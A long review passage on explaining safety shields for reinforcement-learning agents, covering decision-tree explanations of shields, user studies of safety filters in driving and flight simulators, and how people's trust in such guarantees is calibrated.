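Most proposals for explaining agents are not tested with people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found user studies in only 55 of 238 papers. More recent work still relies heavily on computational tests. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, map how quantities in a strategy game affect one another, such as how one side's number of workers affects its number of barracks. They measured the accuracy of these maps on four benchmarks, but their study with people was exploratory, with experts describing the tool as useful for inspecting strategies. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) checks written rules against recordings of the agent. The checks count situations that no rule covers and conditions that appear under two different actions, and they measure how often the rules match what the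 agent did. These checks can detect wrong rules but can't show whether readers understand the rules correctly.

### Convincing but unfaithful explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what actually led the agent to act. Suppose a drone that is exploring at random turns west, and a program adds, "because the wind could have carried it into a building if it had flown north". The statement about the wind may be true, but the explanation is not faithful, because the drone was just as likely to fly north. Someone who believes it will expect the drone to be cautious, even though the drone has not shown any caution.

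According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a common test of faithfulness is to remove whatever the explanation identifies as critical. If the drone supposedly turned because of a building, hiding the building from its sensors should noticeably change how well it flies, while hiding something identified as unimportant should make little difference.

Such tests sometimes rank the same explanations differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces the differences to what each test compares, how it assesses the result and how it combines the results. For example, suppose explanation A scores 0.9 on one flight and 0.1 on another, while B scores 0.4 on both. A has the higher average (0.5 against 0.4), but B has the higher worst score (0.4 against 0.1). Comparing worst scores may suit a safety inspector better,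 because an explanation that fails on the one dangerous flight is of little use.

Saliency maps can mislead people even when they are computed directly from the agent's network. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used these maps and found that the resulting accounts of behaviour were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the scene. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, the maps showed people what influenced the network but left them to guess why it mattered, and they chose a wrong goal more often than the right one for all four agents.

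Another risk comes from explaining a simpler copy of the agent. *ReShap* (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree and asked which action the tree would select in a Ms. Pacman scene. This measures how well people can read the tree. If the original agent remains in control, how well they can predict its actions also depends on how often the tree matches it, because someone who reads the tree perfectly will still mispredict the agent wherever the two differ.

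xSRL's graphs illustrate how large that difference can be. They matched 63.4 per cent of the original agent's actions when nobody attacked it, but only 32 to 34 per cent of the actions of the three protected agents. The error in the risk values ranged from 33 to 63 per cent, although the paper's introduction puts it below 33.5 per cent. Participants still answered most questions about the protected agents correctly, probably because the questions concerned its general behaviour. They might have done much worse at predicting its exact path.

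People may also act on a bad explanation. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, had 17 people direct a simulated car through a city using advice from an assistant that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. The faulty advice came with an irrelevant reason, such as the time of day, and participants knew to watch for such reasons. They accepted faulty advice significantly less often when the explanation was in words than when it was a saliency map. Some participants did worst with the kind of explanation they liked best. Everyone received explanations with the advice, so the study did not test whether explanations made people more compliant overall. The faulty reasons were also unusually easy to recognise, and users would not have the same warning if a reason were plausible but unfaithful.

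### What a fair comparison would hold equal

None of these studies compares a rich explanation with a preference shield. A fair comparison would give both groups similar information and equal time to study it. A person who chooses a preference knows a general rule before the robot moves, so the explanation group should also receive something general, such as a policy summary with reward bars.

The agents should also perform equally well and follow people's preferences equally often. Otherwise, people may rate the shielded agent as clearer because it is more obedient or competent. One way to match the agents is to reward the unshielded one for following the preference, then choose maps on which both follow it equally often and reach the goal about equally fast.

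Finally, the test has to account for how easy each agent is to predict without help. If a shield leaves two equally likely directions in a cell, guessing is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time when all four are open and equally likely. A person who predicts 60 per cent of the shielded drone's moves therefore beats guessing by 10 percentage points, while one who predicts 50 per cent of the unshielded drone's moves beats it by 25. The second person has learned more about how the drone decides, even though the first is better placed to stay out of its way. Researchers would need to report both accuracy and the gain over guessing, along with the accuracy of people who only watched each drone fly.

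## Can people understand the shield itself?

A shield's rule can help observers predict an agent only if they know the rule. With a computed shield, even the engineers may not know all of it. They write the safety specification, but a program turns it into a table of the allowed actions for every state. An engineer can see in the table that the drone may not fly east from 1A, but the table does not include the reason, which is that three gusts in a row could carry the drone into a building four columns away.

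Such tables also get too long to read. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, describe a 300,000-line table for a car's cruise control. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, calls the shield "a sort of black box" for users, who aren't told why an action may be unsafe. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent's neural network is opaque too, so a shielded agent has two parts that people cannot understand. Their method explains the shield but not the network.

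### Turning the table into questions

A decision tree can replace the table. The program by Ashok and colleagues starts with all states in one group. If every state in a group has the same allowed actions, the group becomes an end point of the tree, labelled with those actions. Otherwise the program looks for a yes-or-no question that splits the group into two more uniform ones, and repeats the process for each. The finished tree always allows the same actions as the shield, whereas the simplified copies of agents used in some explanations can differ from the agents they copy.

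Trees for shields tend to be larger than trees for policies. A policy gives a drone one of four directions in each cell, so its tree needs only four labels. A shield gives the drone a set of directions, and there are 16 possible sets. According to Rieder and colleagues, this often makes a shield's tree too large to explain anything.

The size also depends on the questions the program may ask. In our small grid, buildings fill 5A to 5D, and the drone flies north or east. If the program can ask only about the drone's column or its row, the tree for the four columns west of the buildings needs at least 21 nodes, counting both questions and end points. But if we number the rows from A = 1 and let the program compare the two numbers, it needs only two questions to describe the absolute shield:

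| Drone's position | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| Row number higher than column number | North and east |
| Row number equal to column number | North |
| Row number lower than column number | None that is certain to be safe |

This tree has five nodes, and a person could memorise it.

### Three trees instead of one

Rieder and colleagues split the explanation into three trees, so that nobody has to face the whole shield at once. Their program first computes the risk of every action, as for any probabilistic shield, and sorts the states into four categories. With a risk limit of 0.05, the bottom row of the small grid contains all four:

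| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the limit | 1A and 2A |
| Critical | Some actions are within the limit | 3A, where the drone may fly north but not east |
| Dangerous | No action is within the limit, but nothing has happened yet | 4A, where even flying north has a risk of 0.271 |
| Unsafe | The agent has already broken the rule | 5A, inside a building |

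In a dangerous state, the shield allows only the least risky action. The three trees then answer increasingly specific questions:

1. The first tree shows which category a state belongs to and why. The program builds it in advance, together with the shield.
2. The second tree shows which actions the shield allows, or which one is safest if the state is dangerous. It covers only the states that share an end point with the current one in the first tree.
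3. The third, an *execution tree*, shows how a forbidden action could lead to harm even if the agent took only the safest actions afterwards.

In one of Rieder and colleagues' examples, a car is at position 3 and an object is at position 7, so they are 4 metres apart. An operator asks why the car may not keep its speed. The first tree shows that the state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second tree shows that braking is the only safe action at less than 5 metres, and that at greater distances the car could also keep its speed. According to the execution tree, keeping the speed would take the car to position 5, and from there it would hit the object within two steps even if it braked.

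The last tree works like a contrastive explanation. It also answers the objection that the car could have kept its speed now and braked later.

The researchers also tested the method on a frozen lake, where an agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice. Each move has a 5 per cent chance of slipping in another direction, and the limit on the risk of falling in is 0.075. The second tree gives a short rule for dangerous states: move east if any hole in that direction is far enough away, and otherwise head for the nearest safe state. At position (6, 7), the shield forbids moving north. The execution tree shows routes from there into a hole with a total probability of 0.08, just over the limit.

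The actual risk may be higher than 0.08, because the program adds routes to the tree in order of probability and stops when it has enough to justify the ban. In our small grid, for example, flying east from 3A has a risk of about 0.26. The most probable route to a crash is to reach 4A and then be diverted into 5B, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This exceeds the limit of 0.05, so the execution tree would contain no other route. Someone who took 0.09 for the whole risk would underestimate it by about two thirds.

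### How small are the trees?

Rieder and colleagues compared the sizes of the tables and trees for a simulated highway and for a taxiing aircraft that has to stay close to the centre line. Each critical or dangerous end point of the first tree has its own second tree, so the sizes given for the second trees are averages.

| Scenario | Entries in the table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first tree | Nodes in the second tree |
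|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The hierarchy saves nodes in only three of the six cases. It helps most in the hardest highway case, where a reader needs about 102 nodes instead of 555. The paper's appendix gives slightly different tree sizes for this case, just under 70 nodes and an average of 36, but the total is similar. In the second taxiing case and on both fixed-speed highways, the first two trees together are slightly larger than the single tree. In the taxiing case, they have 38 nodes, one more than the single tree.

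Most of the reduction therefore comes from replacing the table with any tree at all. Individual trees can also be much larger than the average. With two lanes and variable speed, one of the second trees has 81 nodes, while the others are small.

Node counts may overstate the benefit for someone asking about a single situation, who follows only one path through each tree. If the trees for the hardest case were perfectly balanced, the path through the single tree would take about eight questions, and the paths through the hierarchy's first two trees would take about nine in total. The hierarchy would still have the advantage that its first five questions establish how serious the situation is.

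The trees also grow when dangers are close together. On random frozen lakes of up to 50 by 50 cells, the trees stayed small when holes covered about 4 per cent of the ice. They grew when holes covered 20 per cent, because cells surrounded by several holes made it harder to separate critical states from dangerous ones. Explanations are therefore likely to be longest where there are many dangers nearby, and people may have the least time to read them there.

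### Who supplies the questions?

Keeping the trees small depends on a user knowing which tests to give the program. These tests, called *predicates*, can combine several variables, like the comparison of row and column in our grid. For the highway, Rieder and colleagues supplied the distance that would remain if the car accelerated, and a test of whether another vehicle would be alongside it at the next step.

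Even so, the first tree for the hardest highway case remained fairly large. It has to cover situations in which the car can either move to the right-hand lane and brake in time or return to the middle lane. The researchers say that a predicate for these situations would make the tree drastically smaller but require more detailed knowledge of the problem. They plan to look for ways to generate predicates automatically.

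Describing a system with well-chosen quantities can make its shield much smaller. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) computed a shield that makes a player hit a ball often enough to keep it bouncing. When they described the ball by its height and velocity, the shield had 1,430,000 cells. Merging neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions reduced these to 2,972 regions without changing what the shield allowed. When they replaced height with mechanical energy, they needed only 1,300 cells, which merged into 79 regions, although the two shields may not allow exactly the same actions.

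But a shorter explanation is not easier to read if the reader must first learn its terms. In the experiments in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), new concepts could add about 20 seconds to people's response times, while lengthening an explanation could add about 10. A term like "remaining distance if accelerating" will soon be familiar to an engineer who uses it every day, but not to a passenger who sees it once.

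### A simple rule or a permissive one

Engineers can also simplify a shield by letting it forbid some safe actions. Ashok and colleagues' program has an option for this. It stops dividing a group as soon as all its states have at least one allowed action in common, and keeps only that action. The result is still safe, but the agent has fewer choices. The cruise control, which has to avoid hitting the car in front and should also keep the gap small, shows what this can cost:

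| Form of the shield | Size | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 300,000 lines | Every safe action |
| Tree with standard questions | 987 nodes | Every safe action |
| Tree with one action per end point | 3 nodes | Only slow down, until it reaches its minimum speed |
| Tree with questions from the physics of motion | 11 nodes | Every safe action |

The three-node rule is easy to understand, but a car that follows it never acts to close the gap. In our small grid, "always fly north" is just as simple and keeps the drone safe if it starts in any cell of the winning region, but the drone then reaches a target in the east only if the wind blows it there.

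Giving up some performance can make a strategy easier to understand. *SOS* (2019) reduced a driving strategy with almost 6 million entries to a tree of about 2,713 nodes, then to 1,247 by letting the car keep a somewhat larger distance while remaining safe. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) also accepts a small loss of performance for a smaller tree, and includes only the decisions that matter. Cano Córdoba suggests that shields could likewise intervene more than safety strictly requires if this makes them easier to understand.

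A stricter shield would also make the agent easier to predict. Someone who knows that the car may only slow down knows what it will do next. But if only one safe action is allowed, a preference shield can't take the user's preference into account. The 11-node tree avoids this problem because it is both short and fully permissive, although people had to know the equations of motion to find it.

### Putting the trees into words

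Most people who encounter a robot will not want to read a tree. Cano Córdoba proposes adding a language model that explains a shield's decision by describing what the environment might do next. Rieder and colleagues also want to explore whether generative AI can make their explanations easier for non-specialists to understand.

A language model could introduce errors that the trees do not have. It might present one route's 9 per cent risk as the drone's total risk, or add a plausible reason that was not part of the calculation. Fixed sentence templates avoid these errors. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, used templates to turn an agent's decision tree into text. For our drone, a template could produce "East is not allowed from 3A because the drone could reach 4A and the wind could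 then blow it into 5B." The wording would be repetitive, but each part would come directly from the execution tree.

### Can people use these explanations?

No known study has tested explanations of a computed shield on people. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes in the tree and leave a user study to future work. Node count is a reasonable first check, since a tree with thousands of nodes is unreadable, but it cannot show whether people would understand a tree with 57 nodes.

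Researchers who represent policies as decision trees face the same gap. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) measures interpretability by the number of end points in a tree and concludes that controlled user studies are still needed. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) suggests that each part of a decision should be small enough to hold in working memory, which is a stricter standard than overall size.

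*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) provides some evidence that more complex explanations make people slower and less satisfied but have much less effect on their accuracy. An engineer checking a shield at a desk could accept that delay, but an operator deciding whether to take control of a moving car could not.

The closest test with people was about a policy rather than a shield. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) asked 231 people to predict what a simulated car on a highway would do, before and after they saw an explanation of its policy. Each person saw the same rules as a decision tree, one of two kinds of text, or a short program.

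People predicted the car's actions significantly better with the tree than with text (p < .001), but they rated text as significantly more usable (p < .05). A designer who relied only on the ratings would therefore choose text. People's experience with computer science and whether they had watched the car crash also affected the results.

This is encouraging for shield trees, but the policy's tree had only 15 nodes, about a quarter as many as the first tree for the hardest highway case. It also led to a single action each time, while a shield's tree often leads to several, and readers may need a second tree to find out which actions those are.

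### What the shield allows and what the agent does

Even someone who understands all three trees may not be able to predict what the agent will do. The trees show which actions the shield forbids, but a neural network chooses among the rest. In a safe state, the shield allows every action. The trees reveal the next action only when the shield allows just one, as with the car 4 metres from an object. The graphs in xSRL also cover the agent's own choices, but they only approximate them.

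The first tree can still help people work out what caused a strange move. If a drone turns away from its target in a safe state, the shield cannot have blocked anything there, so either the agent chose to turn or the wind caused the turn. The agent may still have learned to turn there because of the shield, like the drones that flew all the way around a building to avoid risky cells.

All three trees also depend on the engineers' model of the environment. In the hardest highway case, a shielded car crashed a few times during training, which Rieder and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the model. The trees come from the same model, so they would contain its mistakes and could label an unsafe action as safe. But a short tree can help engineers notice such mistakes. Ashok and colleagues found an error in the original cruise-control model because the 11-node tree was easy to read.

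## How do people react when a safety filter steps in, and is their trust well placed?

Most people will get to know a shield through its interventions rather than its decision trees. To study how interventions feel, Oh and colleagues had 83 people race in a realistic car simulator with one of two safety filters or none.

The study's filters corrected human drivers, whereas a shield corrects a learning agent while a person watches. The study is therefore evidence about how interventions feel, and only indirect evidence about whether a shield makes an agent easier to understand.

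### Two filters on a racetrack

Participants drove around the Silverstone circuit in three sessions, with a less powerful car to overtake. The first and third sessions lasted five minutes each and had no filter. In the second, which lasted ten minutes, 29 people had a last-moment filter, 29 had a smooth one and 25 had none. The groups had similar driving experience, and the researchers told everyone that they might get AI assistance in the second session.

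Both filters used the same learned estimate of safety. The last-moment filter took over the steering, throttle and brakes completely, but only when an accident was about to become unavoidable.

The smooth filter, a control barrier function, let the safety value fall by at most 30 per cent per step. At 30 steps a second, the value could still drop by about two thirds in a tenth of a second. If the driver's input would break the per-step limit, the filter chose from 2,000 mixtures of that input and the safest action, using the one that met the limit with the smallest correction. A driver who braked too late for a bend might therefore get some extra braking, but not a complete takeover.

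Arrows on the screen showed each correction, with longer arrows for larger corrections. A horizontal arrow meant that the filter was steering further left or right than the driver, and a vertical arrow meant that it was changing the throttle or brakes. Both filter groups saw the arrows, so the study cannot show whether they helped.

### Safety, control and comfort

Drivers with the smooth filter hardly ever left the track or hit the other car. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers and had significantly fewer failures overall. They did slightly better than drivers with the last-moment filter, but the difference was not significant. Collisions alone did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because many reckless overtakers ran off the track before they could hit the other car.

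The smooth filter was active for 30.3 per cent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 per cent for the last-moment filter. But it changed the drivers' inputs less. The average distance between the driver's input and the one applied was 0.184 with the smooth filter and 0.305 with the last-moment filter.

After each session, participants rated their experience on five-point scales, using two oppositely worded statements for each quality. They rated the assistant itself only after the second session. The table shows which differences in that session were significant at the .05 level. A dash means the researchers reported no significant difference.

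| Rating | Smooth filter vs no filter | Smooth vs last-moment filter | Consistency of the two answers (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in driving safely | Higher | – | 0.673 |
| Control over the car | – | Higher | 0.716 |
| Smoothness of the drive | – | Higher | 0.775 |
| Satisfaction | Higher | Higher | 0.710 |
| Trust in the assistant | Higher | – | 0.683 |
| Competence of the assistant | Higher | – | 0.540 |
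| How much sense its actions made | – | – | 0.562 |
| Predictability of its actions | – | – | 0.175 |

Drivers with the last-moment filter felt less in control than they had in the first session, and their drive felt less smooth. People apparently minded frequent small corrections less than rarer large ones. The researchers corrected the pairwise tests for comparing three groups, a correction the Naples tests lacked, but they report none for testing eight ratings.

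Oh and colleagues also conclude that the smooth filter does not reduce drivers' sense of control compared with having no filter. The evidence for this is weaker because the difference was not statistically significant. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control. With groups of 25 and 29, a difference must be at least about 0.8 standard deviations for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, so this one could easily have missed a moderate loss of control.

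The researchers tested ten settings of the filter with a trained driving program in place of a person. The settings that gave the smoothest ride also changed the program's inputs the most. The researchers chose the 30 per cent limit as a compromise after trying the filter themselves.

### Did drivers find the interventions predictable?

The questions about predictability come closest to the subject of legibility, but they are the least reliable in the study. Participants rated the statements "The AI Assistant's actions were predictable" and "The AI Assistant's actions surprised me at times". If both measure the same thing, people who agree with one should disagree with the other. *Cronbach's alpha* expresses how consistent such answers are. For two equally spread answers with a correlation of r, once the scores for the negative statement have been reversed, it is

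alpha = 2r / (1 + r)

An alpha of 0.175 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1, compared with 0.56 for the two questions about control. A driver could reasonably agree with both statements about predictability, because an assistant that usually does what they expect can still surprise them sometimes.

On the combined rating, people found the last-moment filter significantly less predictable than no filter. But the unassisted group was rating an assistant that did not exist, so it could hardly have surprised them. The comparison between the two real filters is more useful, and the researchers report no significant difference between them in predictability or in how much sense the actions made.

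So the smooth filter felt better, but the study does not establish that people understood it better.

### A filter on an AI pilot

*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, examines a situation closer to that of someone watching a shielded agent. The 27 participants, most of whom had never flown, sat in a simulated aircraft and searched for enemy ships while an AI pilot flew the plane. Each person worked with four versions of the pilot at two levels of difficulty.

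In one version, participants chose a destination, and a barrier-function filter steered the aircraft there while keeping it out of range of each ship's weapons. The screen showed the planned detour as a green trail. In another version, the pilot could refuse a requested destination. When it refused, it displayed an alert but gave no reason.

Frustration differed significantly between the versions (p = .0005) and was highest with the pilot that refused requests. In interviews afterwards, participants blamed this mainly on having no insight into its reasoning. They liked the version with the filter, and said that knowing damage would be limited made them trust the pilot much more. The statistical results did not strongly support this preference, so the evidence for it is mostly what participants said.

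One version refused requests without giving a reason, while the other fulfilled them by a detour and showed the route in advance. No version had the filter without showing the route, so it is unclear how much showing it contributed. The result still suggests that a shield should offer a safe way to do what the user wants when one exists. However, Jimenez Cortes, Coogan and colleagues, from the same project, report that barrier functions lengthened missions by up to 20 per cent while improving safety.

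Sometimes a robot has no safe way to fulfil a request and has to refuse. *When Robots Say No* (2025) warns that people may then doubt the robot's integrity as well as its ability. In one example, a robot ignores its teammate's command because it is helping a bystander. The teammate does not know about the bystander and may conclude that the robot no longer shares the team's goals. A drone that refuses to fly east from 1A could give a similar impression to a user who does not know about the wind.

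### Automation surprise

*Automation surprise* occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. Research on airline cockpits made the term familiar, and Oh and colleagues note that such surprises have sometimes been fatal. An operator who misreads an intervention may fight it or switch the system off. Some drivers disable lane-keeping assistance that makes the car bounce between the lane markings, even though it does keep the car in its lane.

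Part of the problem is a conflict between the person's goals and the machine's. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 people overtake traffic in a simulator while automation helped to steer. At some point in every automated drive, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. The more the driver's and the automation's steering forces opposed each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. They disliked resistance from the wheel but appreciated gentle guidance in the direction they wanted to go.

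In this experiment the roles were reversed, with people correcting the machine. The participants were few and similar to one another, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary. But the findings fit the racing results, in which the filter that stayed close to the driver's own input felt better.

People may also lose trust when a system behaves correctly. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) describes a simulator experiment with 122 people, whose trust fell both after malfunctions and after the car asked them to take over. Such a request can be the right response when a car reaches its limits. People could similarly lose trust in a drone when its shield correctly sends it on a detour.

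In *Explanations and trust* (2023), Lyons and colleagues note that most research on repairing trust concerns apologies. An apology does not suit an action that was unexpected but not wrong. They therefore used a search-and-rescue scenario to study explanations, which a robot can give without admitting a mistake. After an intervention, a shielded drone could similarly say "I turned back because the wind could have blown me into the tower" to let the user know that it is not faulty.

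### Trust and justified trust

A smooth ride and a good explanation can both increase trust, but more trust is better only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Psychologists call trust *calibrated* when it matches how trustworthy the system is. Suppose a drone completes 95 of every 100 flights without an accident. An operator who expects all 100 to succeed trusts it too much and may stop watching, while one who expects only 60 trusts it too little and may not fly it when it would be useful.

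None of the trust ratings described so far measure calibration. In the racing study, people with the smooth filter trusted their assistant more than people with no filter did, and rightly, because it kept them on the track. But the researchers did not ask participants when the filter would fail. They had not trained it against an opponent trying to cause a crash, so it could not guarantee that there would be no collisions.

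*Over-reliance* means depending on a system beyond what it can do. Oh and colleagues looked for it in the third session, after the filters were gone. Unassisted drivers had become faster with each session, but both filter groups were slower than in the second session and slightly slower than the unassisted group. The filter groups may have relied on the filter instead of learning where to brake, but the differences in lap times were not significant.

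George and colleagues describe how over-reliance develops in cars. People who only monitor a machine have too little to do, so their attention fades and they react more slowly when they have to take over. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance, which show a similar problem in everyday use. Some drivers deliberately got around the check that their hands were on the wheel. Others used the system where it was unsafe because they were inexperienced or its limits were unclear.

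The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, is a more encouraging case. Much like a last-moment filter, it takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) examined its development and concluded that the way engineers designed and tested it helped people to calibrate their trust. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports first-year interviews with F-16 pilots about how their opinions had developed, how well they understood the system and what stories they had heard about it. A pilot's trust can thus depend on other people's experiences, which is important because most pilots will rarely see the system in action.

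According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), pilots can choose between a normal setting and one with smaller safety margins for low flying. The smaller margins avoid needless interventions but protect pilots less. Pilots can also turn the system off, and having this option increased their trust. A user who can switch off a drone's shield might likewise trust it more, but would lose its protection while it was off.

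### Does knowing about a guarantee change trust?

No known experiment has compared people who were told that a learning agent has a shield with people who were not. The racing study did not vary what people knew, and the Naples participants had chosen the shield's preference themselves. The closest evidence comes from other systems with a guarantee.

Test pilots trusted Auto-GCAS more once they knew that it was 98 per cent reliable, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from an experiment in which 520 people imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest it. One group had a human adviser. The other three had an AI adviser that came with either no information about its quality, a certificate from a testing agency, or a mathematical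 proof that it took clients' preferences into account.

| Average result | No information | Certified | Formally verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| How well people felt they knew the adviser's workings and limits (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |
| Amount invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |

The guarantee made no significant difference to trust (p = .52) or to the amount invested (p = .54). It did make people feel they had a clearer idea of the adviser (p < .001). This may be partly an illusion, because the notice described what the proof ensured but gave little information about how the adviser chose investments. A label such as "shielded" could likewise raise people's ratings of their own understanding without helping them predict what the agent will do.

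Tausch and colleagues suggest that participants may not have understood what formal verification is, and that they had little reason to care because the money was imaginary. The test pilots, by contrast, were experts whose lives depended on the system, and they learned a concrete figure. The two results are therefore compatible, but neither shows how a resident would react to a notice about a drone's shield.

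People may need to check for themselves what a guarantee covers. In *LeanSide* (2026), students used a program that translates their mathematical proofs into a form a computer can verify. When students were unsure of a proof, a label marking the whole proof as verified did not immediately make them more confident. Their confidence rose substantially as they checked that each verified step matched what they had meant. A shield could allow a similar check by letting users look up individual situations, such as what the drone may do near their house.

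### How people could trust a shield too much

A shield's guarantee covers only the hazards in its model and specification, but people may take it to cover everything. This has happened with other assurances. Tausch and colleagues cite research on a seal for online shops that covered security and business practices. Shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good.

Such a misunderstanding can cancel out the shield's benefit. Suppose that without intervention, a drone would hit a building 20 times and a construction crane 20 times in 10,000 flights. The shield's map contains the buildings but not the cranes. An attentive operator prevents 90 per cent of the accidents the drone would otherwise have.

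| | Building accidents | Crane accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, attentive operator | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Shield, attentive operator | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shield, operator who prevents only half | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The shield halves the number of accidents if the operator stays attentive. But if the operator relaxes and catches only half of the remaining dangers, more accidents happen than without the shield. In this example, the shield makes flights safer only if the operator still prevents more than 80 per cent of the crane accidents.

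Experience may not correct the mistake, because people judge a system heavily by its results. After the investment decision, Tausch and colleagues told half the participants that their adviser had made a profit and the other half that it had made a loss. Trust was much higher after a profit (d = 1.25), although participants were told that the market was partly responsible. An operator who has watched 500 flights without an accident may likewise credit the shield, even if no crane stood near any route.

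The way a shield displays its interventions can also distort trust. If it corrects the agent silently, observers may think the agent itself is cautious. They could then badly misjudge what would happen without the shield, as with the robots that collided in almost every episode once their filter was removed. If the shield shows every correction, people can see how often the agent attempts something unsafe. But they may take the corrections as a sign of danger, when the corrections also mean that the shield is working.

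### Telling users about the limits

A warning about what a shield does not cover will probably lower people's trust at first. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust* (2025), some people received information about an automated car's risks before they experienced its performance. Those who learned of high risks trusted it less than people who received no such information (p = .017), while those who learned of low risks trusted it more (p < .001).

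The warning may also have softened the effect of later errors. When the car made mistakes, perceived risk rose more among people without any risk information than among those who had read about high risks. This difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that a warning can prevent a sudden collapse of trust. Tausch and colleagues found no clear support for their expectation that a strong guarantee makes a failure more damaging. The drop in trust after a loss differed somewhat across the four advisers (p = .038), but follow-up tests found no difference between any two of them.

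A specific notice, such as "this drone avoids the buildings on its map but cannot detect cranes", shows an operator where to look, which a general warning such as "the system may make mistakes" does not. The operator can also worry less about buildings, so the notice could correct too little trust as well as too much. Engineers can write such notices only for gaps they know about, and the most dangerous hazard may be one that nobody thought to include in the model.
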